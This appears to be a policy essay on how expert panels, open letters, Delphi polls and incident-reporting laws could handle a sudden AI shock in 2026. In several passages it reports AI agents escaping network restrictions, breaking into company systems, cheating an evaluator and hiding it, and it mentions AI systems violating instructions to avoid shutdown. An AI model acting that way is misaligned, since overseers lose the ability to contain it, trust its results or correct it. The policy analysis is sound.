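In the July report, the members suggested the environment, child safety and the effectiveness of AI rules as subjects for briefs. They then changed their plans because of incidents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests. Between May and July 2026, AI agents there got around network restrictions and broke into parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents also cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. No human directed the individual steps.

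The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, on 21 September. Its members explained how training can produce agents whose goals conflict with what people intended, and how greater ability can help these agents find loopholes and conceal what they do. They found that stopping these agents did not prove that humans could stop more capable ones. They gave no probability for a severe loss of control, and they described safety practices from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity as options rather than recommendations.

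The second brief, published in November just before a summit on AI safety in Barbados, covers how countries can benefit from AI without building the most advanced models themselves. They can adapt openly available models or develop tools for a single task, according to Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026). UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, a summary from the UN's innovation network, adds that people can get around a model's protections more easily in some languages with little training data, a safety problem that English speakers may not notice.

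### How the three compare

| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN panel on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Six to seven years per cycle | About a year, with short updates in between | A report every year, with briefs in between |
| Who approves the text | Governments, line by line for the summary | The writers, under Bengio | The 40 members |
| Treatment of dissent | Fixed terms for confidence and likelihood; can record governments' differing views | Describes competing positions but not who holds them | "Broad consensus", with no list of what members reject |
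| Government buy-in | High, because governments approve the findings, but the US has ordered its own withdrawal | Limited: governments nominate advisers but don't approve findings | 117 countries voted for the members, the US voted against, and none approves the findings |

### Speed and scrutiny

A six-year cycle would be far too slow for AI, because a report that took that long to write would describe systems nobody used any more. If the length of the software tasks that AI can complete keeps doubling every seven months, the slower of the two rates the UN panel cites, it will grow more than a thousandfold in six years.

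Annual reports reduce this problem, but they are still too slow for a shock. According to 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI*, OpenAI confirmed on 21 July that its agents were responsible for the Hugging Face break-in. The UN panel published its brief exactly two months later. By then Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic and President Trump had called fears of AI destroying humanity a hoax, so politicians had taken sides on the danger before the panel published anything about the incident.

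The UN says the panel is meant to be an "early-warning system" that helps governments anticipate risks. It partly worked that way. On 1 July, the members warned that evidence was accumulating of AI agents violating their instructions, and later that month the public learned about the Hugging Face break-in. An official who had read the warning would have been less surprised and might have asked better questions. This is a benefit of having a standing panel, although a general warning isn't enough for an official to know what to do during a specific incident.

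The panel works faster by checking less. Its thematic briefs get less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports, as the Council on Foreign Relations notes, and the members released the first brief as an "advance unedited version". They promised to post updated versions and keep the old ones available. This helps because a government can use an early draft in September and see later whether any findings changed. It would help more if the members marked which findings they expected to revise.

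### Politics

Delegates from the United States feared that the UN would use its work on AI to "regulate or stifle" the technology. The UN replies that the panel can't set rules or enforce anything, and that its findings are not subject to UN review or approval. This answers the American concern about the panel fairly well, but the panel's work could still be political because its members choose which subjects to cover and how to describe them.

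Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, criticise the first brief for this reason. Dignum sat on the UN advisory body that proposed the panel, so she does not oppose the idea itself. They argue that the Hugging Face break-in was a familiar failure of security and corporate oversight, and that the panel presented it as a technical mystery about AI. A reader who blames the model will want more safety research, while one who blames the company may want to make it pay for the damage.

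Their criticism is partly fair, because the panel discussed legal liability mostly as one difficult option among others. But the members themselves drew the immediate lesson that OpenAI had neglected basic cybersecurity, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). They also considered the training methods a graver problem, because better security measures might not contain agents that can understand them and plan around them.

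In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) makes a similar complaint about the July report. The panel based its definition of AI on earlier ones from the OECD and the European Union, but its changes to the wording make the people who design these systems less visible. Salvaggio thinks the panel did this to seem neutral and worries that governments will copy the definition into policy. It would be hard to prove that one definition has such an effect, but laws do borrow definitions. An IPCC approval session would have let governments formally object to this one, but they had no such chance here.

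Member states can also influence the panel without editing its text. In February, China's delegate urged the members to treat capacity-building as a "core issue", and their second brief was on that subject. Many developing countries also wanted this and care a great deal about it, so the choice isn't evidence of improper pressure. But the members could avoid such suspicion by publishing how they choose subjects. In October, Tucker and her colleagues were still complaining about the panel's "structural opacity".

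The panel's secretariat is also disputed. Oweke reports that governments wanted the UN to provide only administrative and logistical help, and didn't want its digital technology office to be in charge of that help. That office now coordinates the secretariat, which can also give "other substantive support" when the members ask for it. The UN says the secretariat doesn't direct the scientific work.

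The panel has the least support where it could have the most influence, which is a harder problem than the disputes about its independence. American and Chinese companies develop almost all the leading general-purpose models. The United States also has about 75% of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers, according to the panel's July report. If the American government ignores the panel, a consensus among other governments can still help them protect their hospitals and banks, but it will have little direct effect on how companies build the most advanced AI.

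Line-by-line approval probably would not have won United States support in 2026, since the country has also withdrawn its support from the IPCC, which uses that process. It might have made the findings harder for other governments to ignore, but it would also have let any of them delay the summary. With AI changing this fast, it seems better to publish without governments' approval, even though they will feel less bound by the result.

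### Two panels with one leader

Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel with the journalist Maria Ressa. Two other UN panel members, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, were senior advisers on the 2026 safety report. Given this overlap, readers may reasonably ask why both the report and the panel are needed.

The UN mainly justifies its panel by saying that it is the first global scientific body devoted to AI and that it provides ongoing assessments, unlike "one-off reports". This justification is weak because the safety report has had two full editions and several shorter ones. The safety report's team took a better approach by narrowing its subject and leaving wider social questions to others. But the UN panel then devoted its first brief to loss of control, one of the safety report's main subjects.

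Some duplication can be useful, because governments have more reason to believe a conclusion if two panels study the same danger separately and both reach it. But Bengio leads both panels, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. An error that he and his closest colleagues share could easily appear in both reports.

The UN panel contributes most where its membership differs from that of other expert groups. In the July report, for example, the members describe machine translation into Tigrinya, which millions of people speak in Eritrea and Ethiopia. One system turned "You have been given intravenous antibiotics" into a sentence about insecticides. A panel drawn mainly from the countries that build AI might not have looked for this problem, and a health ministry in East Africa can act on it at once.

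### Evidence that companies hold

Climate scientists can check most of the IPCC's work against published studies and public measurements. AI panels are in a much weaker position because a few companies hold a lot of the important evidence. AI agents at OpenAI were already misbehaving while the UN panel was finishing its July report. The panel's members wrote in the executive summary that AI systems had violated safety instructions in order to avoid being shut down, but their examples came from laboratories. Stronger evidence was in OpenAI's records, which the members couldn't see.

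The September brief relied on disclosures from OpenAI and Hugging Face, wider research, and an independent investigation by the evaluator METR. The METR investigation shows that outsiders can examine a serious incident without waiting for the companies' own account. But the resolution gives the panel no power to demand records. If a company keeps an incident secret, the panel's annual report will be wrong without anyone on the panel knowing.

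Companies also take part in the assessments. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft were among the industry reviewers of the 2026 safety report. Four of the UN panel's 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies, and Oweke doubts that governments can shield a panel with such members from the industry's influence. The UN points to its disclosure rules, which let readers see who has an interest in the outcome but don't help the panel find out what a company has left out.

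Excluding everyone from industry would remove one source of bias, but also some of the people who best understand the newest systems. Requiring companies to report serious incidents, as Casper and his co-authors propose, would be a better remedy. A panel could then work from a full set of cases instead of the few that become public, and could count how often agents break out of tests, which nobody outside the companies can do now.

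## Can experts reach agreement faster by other routes?

The UN panel took two months to publish a short brief on the break-in at Hugging Face, which is fast by the standards of science. An essay from the blog Planned Obsolescence compares scientists to courts, which ignore rumours even when they are true. Scientists are also wary of speculative arguments, so they often reach the truth later than a few far-sighted individuals. For example, Svante Arrhenius estimated in 1896 how much human carbon dioxide emissions would warm the planet, about eighty years before there was anything close to a scientific consensus.

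AI can also change before researchers finish studying it. The evaluator METR ran a randomised trial in which AI tools from early 2025 seemed to slow programmers down a little. When METR tried to study the tools of late 2025, programmers dropped out or changed what they worked on, because they didn't want to risk having to do their normal tasks without AI.

The essay's author still thinks a consensus on AI's dangers could form in time, since each new model gives researchers more to test. In most attempts to speed this up, experts provide only a signature, a list of research topics, a position on one narrow dispute, or a number, rather than a full assessment.

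### Signing a statement

On 13 July 2026, more than 200 economists and AI researchers released "We Must Act Now", an 88-word statement. According to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026), sixteen Nobel laureates were among the first signers. Erik Brynjolfsson, who co-wrote the study of young American workers, organised the statement with fellow economists Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham.

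The signers agree that AI may become radically more powerful within ten years. They agree that this could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster, and that large job losses and large gains in living standards are both possible. They also agree that economists, policymakers and technology leaders must act now to understand the economics of AI and to build whatever is needed to "steer" it so that it complements people.

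The first two points commit signatories to little. An economist could sign whether they put the chance of such a transformation at 5% or 95%. FEE's opinion piece *We Need to Do Nothing About AI* (2026) complains that "could" qualifies every prediction. The third point is a real commitment but a vague one, without specifying a law, tax or agency. Platformer's *The loudest warning about AI and jobs yet* notes the lack of a specific request and reports that one of Brynjolfsson's priorities is better data.

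The statement's vagueness attracted a wide range of people. Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* lists Paul Krugman on the left and Niall Ferguson and Tyler Cowen on the right among nearly 2,000 signatories within days. A month earlier, the Wall Street Journal had asked 16 leading economists how AI would affect the number of jobs. Half expected no net change, five expected losses and three expected growth, yet all 16 could have signed the statement without changing their minds.

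John Cochrane, an economist at Stanford's Hoover Institution, objected on X that policymakers would be acting "before they have any idea what they're doing". On a podcast from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, he argued that the signers had skipped the steps economists normally expect of anyone who proposes a regulation: identifying a market failure, showing that the regulation would fix it, and considering how regulators might fail. Cochrane also sees no shortage of research on AI, and thinks governments can deal with problems as they appear, as they did with airline safety. He suspects that AI companies like the idea of regulation because it keeps out competitors. The signers include OpenAI's finance chief and a co-founder of Anthropic, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Over 200 experts call for urgent action to tackle AI’s economic impact* (2026).

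Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate at MIT who signed the statement, defends the part that Cochrane attacks. He argues that the pursuit of artificial general intelligence is in effect a plan to displace people from meaningful work, so waiting means accepting a direction that companies have already chosen. He said that he could not have signed the first version of the statement, and that he revised it after the organisers approached him.

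The economics writer Noah Smith quotes this admission on his blog, Noahpinion, and guesses that the words about steering were added to get Acemoglu to sign. Smith refused to sign. He expects that if he had signed and the organisers later published detailed policies, people would associate him with those policies, since few would remember who signed which text. He also thinks steering is impossible, because inventors can't tell whether their inventions will replace workers or help them. For example, Geoffrey Hinton predicted the end of human radiologists, but their hiring and pay then boomed.

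Smith's second argument works well against a committee that tries to pick good inventions, but Acemoglu's proposals are broader. They include reconsidering how governments tax capital gains and wages, as Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu says AI and liberal democracy share the same crisis*. A government can stop favouring machines over workers in its tax code without forecasting what any machine will do.

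Whether Cochrane's advice to wait is sound depends on how much time there will be. Korinek points out that societies had decades to adapt to steam, electricity and computers, but may have only a few years to adapt to AI. If he is right, a government that waits until mass layoffs begin to design wage insurance (payments to people who have to take a worse-paid job) will be too late. But wage insurance doesn't steer AI, so someone could support it and still share Cochrane's objection.

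Brynjolfsson's long-time co-author Andrew McAfee tried to separate responding from steering. In *Why I Didn't Sign the AI Open Letter*, he rewrote the statement to call for the capacity to "respond quickly and effectively" and left out steering. I think this version is better for handling a shock, because economists who expect very different things from AI can all want a government that notices trouble early, and the wording doesn't favour one side of the dispute over who should direct technology.

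#### Two earlier statements

The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, from May 2023, was even shorter. Its signers agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, like preventing pandemics and nuclear war. The organisers said they wanted to create "common knowledge" that many experts took the danger seriously. This aim is sensible according to the theory of public signals, because a researcher who worries privately may keep quiet for fear of looking foolish, but can speak more freely once everyone has seen that Hinton signed.

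The Future of Life Institute's October 2025 statement made a much more definite demand, for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. It attracted over 50,000 signers, including five Nobel laureates, according to the Center for AI Safety. But the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, who had both signed the 2023 statement, did not sign this one.

| | Extinction risk, 2023 | Superintelligence, 2025 | "We Must Act Now", 2026 |
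|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 22 words | 30 words | 88 words |
| What signers want | Make reducing the risk a global priority | Ban superintelligence until two conditions are met | Understand AI's economics and steer AI |
| Heads of leading AI companies | Several signed | Those of OpenAI and Anthropic did not | No head of a leading company among the signers named in early reports |
| Could an outsider tell whether governments had complied? | Hardly | Yes | Hardly |

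None of the three statements shows how many experts read the text and declined to sign, so two hundred signatures could represent nearly the whole profession or a small, well-connected part of it. Signatures also can't show how strongly the signers believe a statement or which part they care about. A minister who knew only that Brynjolfsson signed both the 2023 and the 2026 texts would have little idea what he wanted her to do.

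Short statements can be more useful when they respond to a particular proposal. The economists who opposed the US Treasury's bank rescue plan in September 2008 published their letter within about five days of the plan's release. They could be specific because they had a plan to assess. In an AI shock, experts could use a similar letter to warn a government that its draft emergency order has a serious flaw, but the letter would be less help if the government had no draft.

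### Agreeing on what to study

People who disagree about how dangerous AI is can often agree on what they need to find out. This is the idea behind the Singapore Consensus, a list of research priorities for making AI safe. Singapore's government organised the first meeting in April 2025 and a second on 18 and 19 May 2026. The new edition of the list is dated July 2026.

More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to it. They included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, and of the Chinese companies Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei. Researchers from the British, Japanese and Korean AI institutes also took part. The steering committee had leading scientists from both the United States and China, a combination few other processes have had.

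The writers began with a draft based on the previous edition, the International AI Safety Report, and other lists of research priorities. They sent it to the steering committee and all the participants, then revised it several times in response to written comments and the discussions in Singapore. They describe no vote and no way to record dissent. "Consensus" here therefore means the writers judged a point to have broad support.

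The priorities fall into four areas:

- **Risk assessment**, or finding out what a system can do and how likely it is to cause harm. The writers want tests that models can't easily recognise as tests.
- **Development**, which covers safety methods that developers use before release. For models that anyone can download, the writers want ways to remove dangerous knowledge so that nobody can easily train it back in.
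- **Control**, meaning ways to monitor a system in use and intervene.
- **Societal resilience**, a new area in 2026. The writers added it because growing misuse had shown that prevention was not enough. It includes faster repair of software flaws and screening of orders for synthetic DNA.

A companion report sets out ten principles for managing AI agents. One is "least privilege", under which an agent that books flights gets access to a calendar and a payment card but not to the company's whole email archive.

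Rivals can agree on all this because they lose little by it. The writers compare AI companies to Boeing and Airbus, which compete for orders but share safety information because a crash hurts both. They apply the same reasoning to governments and list tests and risk standards among rivals' common interests.

The text also reported a broad expectation among scientists that hacking abilities like those of Claude Mythos would spread, in some cases through open models, and cause disruption within months. Attacks with cheap open models rose that autumn. Nobody has shown that those models were as capable as Mythos, so the prediction was only partly successful, but a security manager who took the warning seriously when it came out would have had at least a few weeks to prepare.

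The biggest weakness is that the list is long. Its priorities for policymakers cover seven fields, from cyberattacks to mental health, each with several urgent tasks. Participants could agree by adding their own concerns, without deciding whose to remove. A funder with money for three projects would still have to choose, and the experts would probably start to disagree over that choice.

The paper also leaves out policy research, so it doesn't consider how a government should respond to an incident or whether companies should slow down. It acknowledges that companies could have prevented many recent incidents with existing methods, and that better methods won't help unless developers have reasons to use them. More agreement about research wouldn't have stopped a company that was ignoring existing research.

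### A standing process at NeurIPS

Bommasani wants AI researchers to work on some of the policy disputes that Singapore left out, and proposes three cheap pilots for NeurIPS to test whether the conference should try to build consensus at all.

The first is a permanent working group of prominent AI researchers and people who study AI policy. It would meet throughout the year and present its conclusions at the December conference. The second is a one-year trial of a special track for papers. It would invite surveys of scientists' opinions, analyses of why studies conflict, and methods such as "if-then" protocols, in which people agree on what they would do if a certain event occurred. The third is a public debate on a disputed question, with surveys before and after the conference to measure how much researchers agree. Researchers in language processing ran a similar survey in 2022, on subjects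 such as industry influence and concerns about general AI.

Bommasani suggests starting with two questions that depend mostly on technical knowledge. The first is which tests of AI models to trust. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to use evaluation methods that reflect the "state of the art", but scientists haven't agreed on what that is. A working group could judge whether each test measures what it is supposed to, estimate what it costs to run, and identify dangers for which no good test exists. The second question is which models a law should cover. A group might consider covering only models that exceed two thresholds, one for training computation and one for scores on a test of dangerous capabilities.

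These are good choices because officials have to settle both questions anyway. Economists could benefit from a similar effort. In July 2026 Lichtenberg described how Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, compared five measures of how exposed a job is to AI. Two use records of how people use chatbots, while others rely on expert opinion, ChatGPT's own ratings or job advertisements. The measures differ most on the jobs people worry about most, such as telemarketers and tax preparers. If one minister reads that a quarter of jobs are highly exposed and another reads that half are, the two figures may come from different measures. A working group might be able to resolve these differences in a few months, long before anyone could agree on a forecast.

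Some researchers will object that a scientific conference should stay out of policy, especially when some American politicians are hostile to scientists. Bommasani replies that NeurIPS already shapes scientific agreement through peer review and accepts papers on AI policy. His answer is reasonable for a question like whether a test works, but weaker for thresholds, because a threshold determines which companies have to obey a law, and many NeurIPS researchers work for those companies.

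Changes in opinion after a debate can also be hard to interpret. If 60% of attendees oppose computation thresholds before a debate and 45% oppose them afterwards, some attendees may have learned something, or they may have been swayed by the more charming speaker. The organisers could ask people which argument changed their minds and publish the answers, which would be more useful to a regulator than the two percentages.

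A process built around a yearly conference can't respond to a shock between conferences unless its working group has permission to speak for itself. The process could do more by settling some questions before a crisis. For example, a government that already knows which hacking test experts trust can ask for that test on the first day.

### Asking in rounds

The Delphi method is a way to collect judgements from experts without having them argue face to face. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American think tank, developed it in the 1950s. It works like this:

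1. An organiser sends each expert the same questions, and everyone answers separately.
2. The organiser sends back a summary of the answers and the reasons for them, without names.
3. The experts answer again, and those far from the middle may have to explain why.
4. The organiser repeats this until the answers stop changing, then reports the middle of the range and how far apart the experts still are.

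In an early experiment, RAND asked seven experts how many atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to cut American arms production by a given amount. Their first answers ran from 50 to 5,000. After five questionnaires, sent about a week apart, the range was 167 to 360.

Anonymity keeps junior experts from deferring to famous ones and lets people change their minds without embarrassment. The first round also protects against information cascades, since the organiser collects everyone's judgement before anyone sees the others'. In an open letter, by contrast, later signers can see who has already signed.

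But a narrower range of answers is not always a better one. People may move towards the middle because they have heard a good argument or because they are tired of explaining themselves. A 2001 review by the forecasting researchers Gene Rowe and George Wright found that Delphi groups were more accurate than a simple average of separate answers in twelve studies, less accurate in two and tied in two. However, most such experiments use questions with known answers, whereas nobody can check a panel's estimate of whether AI will escape human control.

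Delphi can also produce policy advice. In November 2022, *Nature* published a Delphi panel's recommendations for ending Covid-19 as a public health threat. The panel of 386 experts in more than 100 countries agreed on 41 statements and 57 recommendations. These were far more specific than any of the AI statements, but the panel finished nearly three years after the pandemic began.

### Making opponents work together

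In an adversarial collaboration, people on opposite sides of a dispute design a study together and agree beforehand on what results would count against each side. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman promoted these collaborations and took part in a successful one. He had found in 2010 that day-to-day happiness stopped rising above an income of about $75,000 a year, but Matthew Killingsworth found in 2021 that it kept rising. Because the data already existed, they could settle the dispute by reanalysing it together, with Barbara Mellers as referee, and they reported in 2023 that happiness levels off only among the unhappiest people.

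The Forecasting Research Institute tried the method on AI in 2023 and published the results in March 2024 as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. It recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters. For about two months, the two groups read each other's arguments, talked, and looked for "cruxes", meaning questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds about the danger by 2100.

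A good crux is hard to find, because a consistent person's current estimate must equal the average of her estimates after each possible answer, weighted by how likely she thinks each answer is. Suppose Anna puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 20% and Ben puts it at 0.1%. As a possible crux, they consider whether an independent evaluator will find, by 2030, an AI that can copy itself and avoid being shut down. Anna thinks a yes is 50% likely. A yes would raise her estimate to 26%, and a no would lower it to 14%. Ben thinks a yes is only 10% likely. It would raise his estimate to 0.55%, and a no would lower it to 0.05%.

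The gap between them shrinks from about 20 percentage points to 14 if the answer is no, but grows to more than 25 if the answer is yes, even though Ben is then over five times as worried as before. Evidence can therefore move both people in the right direction and still leave them further apart.

In the real study, the worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from about 25% to 20%. The sceptics' median barely changed, from 0.1% to 0.12%. One of the best cruxes was similar to Anna and Ben's question, and the researchers expected its answer to narrow the remaining 20-point gap by only about one percentage point.

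The result was disappointing, but the researchers learned why the groups disagreed. The groups differed mostly about the longer run and about how much evidence an extraordinary claim needs. A lack of effort or understanding was probably not the main reason. They expected fairly similar things by 2030. When the researchers asked about a wider set of terrible outcomes over the next thousand years, the worried group's median estimate was 40% and the sceptics' was 30%. A government that read only the figures for 2100 would have missed how much the two groups had in common.

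An earlier project by the same researchers ended similarly. In 2022, 169 superforecasters and experts spent four months in a tournament that rewarded them for persuading each other. At the end, AI experts still put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and superforecasters put it at 0.38%. The tournament also asked whether AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Superforecasters gave this a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%, and it happened in July 2025.

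The institute's later LEAP survey involves no debate between opponents, yet the gap between its experts and superforecasters over AI's importance has halved. The questions and participants were different, so the two methods can't be compared directly. Still, the result suggests that watching AI improve may persuade sceptics more than two months of conversation does. People who want a consensus on the long-run danger may therefore have to wait for events, which is a problem if those events include the one they want to prevent.

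### What could be ready within days

Experts can give a judgement quickly if someone has chosen them in advance. The University of Chicago has polled a fixed panel of leading economists for more than a decade. Each member says whether they agree with a short statement and how confident they are, and the university publishes each answer under the member's name. In late March 2020, soon after American lockdowns began, 80% agreed that lifting severe lockdowns too early would do more economic damage than keeping them, and none disagreed. A poll like this can quickly show that experts agree, though it can't create agreement. Unlike an open letter, it also counts the people who are unsure.

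Experts have also made structured judgements during an emergency. After a volcano on the Caribbean island of Montserrat began erupting in 1995, scientists there gave their estimates separately and combined them to advise the authorities. They gave more weight to people who had done better on test questions with known answers. LEAP's growing record of who forecasts AI well over months could support a similar system for AI, though nobody knows whether the same people would do well on questions about the distant future.

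Of these methods, a short Delphi exercise with a standing panel therefore seems the most promising for a shock. Suppose such a panel had existed on 21 July 2026, when OpenAI confirmed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Thirty specialists could have answered a question separately by the next evening, read one another's reasons overnight, and answered again on the 23rd. The right question would have been something like "Could agents at other companies break out the same way this month?" Asking whether humanity is losing control of AI would have reproduced the old gap between 20% and 0.12%.

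The panel would have to publish its members' disagreements and reasons along with the result. Organisers should also write and test most of the questions in advance, because small changes in wording can change the answers a lot, as they did in the survey by Grace and colleagues.

Whatever its method, a poll in July would also have left the thirty specialists guessing about how OpenAI's agents got out, because they would not have had OpenAI's records. The UK AI Security Institute could judge Mythos quickly in April because it had access to the model. A standing panel would need a similar arrangement with each large AI company, signed before the emergency, that gives a few panel members the relevant records within a day.

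## Who would coordinate the response to a sudden AI shock?

Nobody is in charge of the whole response. Companies, state and national agencies, central banks and a few international channels would each handle part of it. Some AI companies already have to report serious incidents to a government, but they have days to do it, and their reports go to officials rather than to a panel of scientists.

| Stage | What exists in December 2026 | What is only planned or proposed |
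|---|---|---|
| Detect | Companies' own monitoring, national cyber agencies, an OECD monitor of news reports | Access to companies' records for outsiders within a day |
| Report | A 15-day deadline in California; 2 to 15 days under a voluntary EU code | A 72-hour deadline in New York, from January 2027 |
| Judge | Government AI institutes; a US review of some models before release | A standing panel of experts |
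| Decide | National authorities with general powers | Laws written for AI emergencies |
| Communicate | Each agency's own announcements; a US-China agreement to set up an incident channel | A standing US-China body with regular meetings |
| Recover | A US clearinghouse for software fixes, ordered in June | Court review of emergency limits on AI models |

### Detecting and reporting an incident

An AI company will usually be the first to know that its model has done something dangerous. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours, according to the text of the law on Counsel Stack.

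A 15-day reporting deadline is long for a sudden shock. Japan's wave of 830 reported breaches lasted 16 days, so a company that learned on the first day that attackers were using its model could have said nothing for nearly the whole wave and still met the deadline.

Many alarming incidents wouldn't qualify at all. The law covers:

- tampering with or theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) that leads to death or injury
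- harm from a catastrophic risk, which an analysis for the California State Assembly puts at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage
- loss of control of a model that leads to death or injury
- a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

The break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody, so probably only the last heading would have required OpenAI to report it, and OpenAI's lawyers could have disputed whether "materially" applied. A law meant to give early warning should cover more near misses than this one does.

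The public can't request the reports. They go to legislators and the governor, and companies may black out trade secrets first, as CalMatters (2025) explains. Under the California Legislature's *SB 53*, the state's Attorney General can seek fines from companies that don't comply, but the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* finds it unclear what happens after a report arrives. The first annual report on these incidents is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. Until then, a hospital in Ohio or a ministry in Kenya will learn little from what companies file with the state.

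New York's RAISE Act will shorten the reporting deadline to 72 hours. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, and a new office in the state's financial regulator will run the system, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). A report has to give the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the incident involved the company's internal use of a model, according to IRMI. A company could write that in an hour, which is sensible for a first report, but it isn't required to include who else is in danger or how they could protect themselves.

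Davis Polk's *New York joins California* notes that the new office can also accept federal rules as an alternative standard for reporting. This could spare companies from filing different reports in every state, though the federal government would first have to write suitable rules.

In the European Union, the deadline for reporting an AI incident depends on the harm. The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 gives them two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious security breach such as stolen weights, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. These deadlines apply to a first report, and the company can add details later.

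The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that collects AI incidents from news reports. In February 2025 it also published a common format with 29 criteria so that countries can compare cases. The monitor is useful for spotting trends but can't give early warning of anything journalists haven't heard about.

Companies can warn each other faster than any of these systems can. In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed to share information about threats and weaknesses in their models. But the agreement is voluntary, and a company that admits a weakness reveals it to its competitors. Outsiders also can't check what the members leave out.

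### Judging how dangerous it is

Since June the United States has been building its own, more secretive version of the early access that let Britain's AI Security Institute test Claude Mythos so quickly. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, published as the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), describes a voluntary process:

1. A developer asks whether its new model is a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, using a classified test of hacking ability.
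2. The government gets access to the model for up to 30 days before the developer gives it to other trusted partners.
3. The government and the developer choose those partners together, so that organisations such as banks and power companies can strengthen their defences before the public release.

If such a model then caused a scare, officials would already have test results, but only on hacking. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also warns of gaps if big developers decline to take part or 30 days proves too short. Open models are outside the framework, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), although attackers used cheap ones that autumn. Allies may not benefit. The administration hasn't published the framework, and Conner (2026) asks in *The Many Open Questions* whether it prevents companies from sharing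 models with foreign governments.

People disagree about whether the process is really voluntary. The order rules out any "mandatory governmental licensing", and the law firm Ropes & Gray calls it voluntary in form but notes how much machinery it sets up (*Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order*, 2026). Ten days after Trump signed it, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from its two most advanced models. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it shut the models down for everyone (Cody, *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold*, 2026).

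A senior official said the government imposed export controls on Anthropic's latest AI models because of the company's "recklessness" in dealing with weaknesses in Fable 5 (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). The government lifted the controls nearly three weeks later, after Anthropic agreed to more safeguards. Brian Egan, a former legal adviser to the State Department, called the controls "unprecedented" (Egan, 2026, *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*). Hendrix (2026), in *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*, saw the controls as further evidence that companies and officials need a more stable system.

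The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps together amount to licensing. Two weeks after the order to Anthropic, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and in July it reportedly got a "green light" for a broad launch. Adam Conner wrote both this piece and the article on the framework's open questions, so they count as one opinion. The think tank opposes much of what the administration does, but people with different politics also worry about licensing. In *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing*, a critic who dislikes heavy regulation calls the order groundwork for it, even though the review period had shrunk from 90 days in an earlier draft to 30.

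Conner's description seems closer to how companies now have to behave. No published rule requires them to wait for approval, but after June a company would be foolish to assume it could ignore a request without consequences. A normal licensing system would at least have public criteria and a right of appeal. The secrecy also makes the framework much less useful in a shock, because if the NSA finds that a model can break into banks, a bank in Brazil needs to know that too.

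### Telling other countries

Governments have much older arrangements for nuclear and health emergencies. After the reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986, the Soviet Union said nothing publicly for two days, until a Swedish nuclear plant detected the radiation. That September, governments adopted a convention that obliges a country to notify others if an accident could send radioactive material across its borders. The country can do so through the International Atomic Energy Agency, which passes the warning on but doesn't take command of the response.

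The rules for disease are more precise. A government has 48 hours to assess a suspicious outbreak and then 24 hours to notify the WHO if it answers yes to at least two of four questions:

- Is the effect on public health serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk that it will spread internationally?
- Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

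Officials can report an outbreak without agreeing on how bad it will become. A similar rule would suit AI, because experts who disagree about superintelligence could still agree that an agent had broken into another company's computers and that this was unexpected.

The WHO can also act on unofficial reports. It spotted a notice about pneumonia cases in Wuhan on 31 December 2019 and asked China about it the next day. China replied on 3 January, though the rules call for a first answer within 24 hours. Honest reporting can harm the country that does it. When South Africa reported the Omicron variant in November 2021, many countries banned travellers from southern Africa within days, against the WHO's advice. A government that expects a ban on its AI companies' products would have a similar reason to delay reporting a problem.

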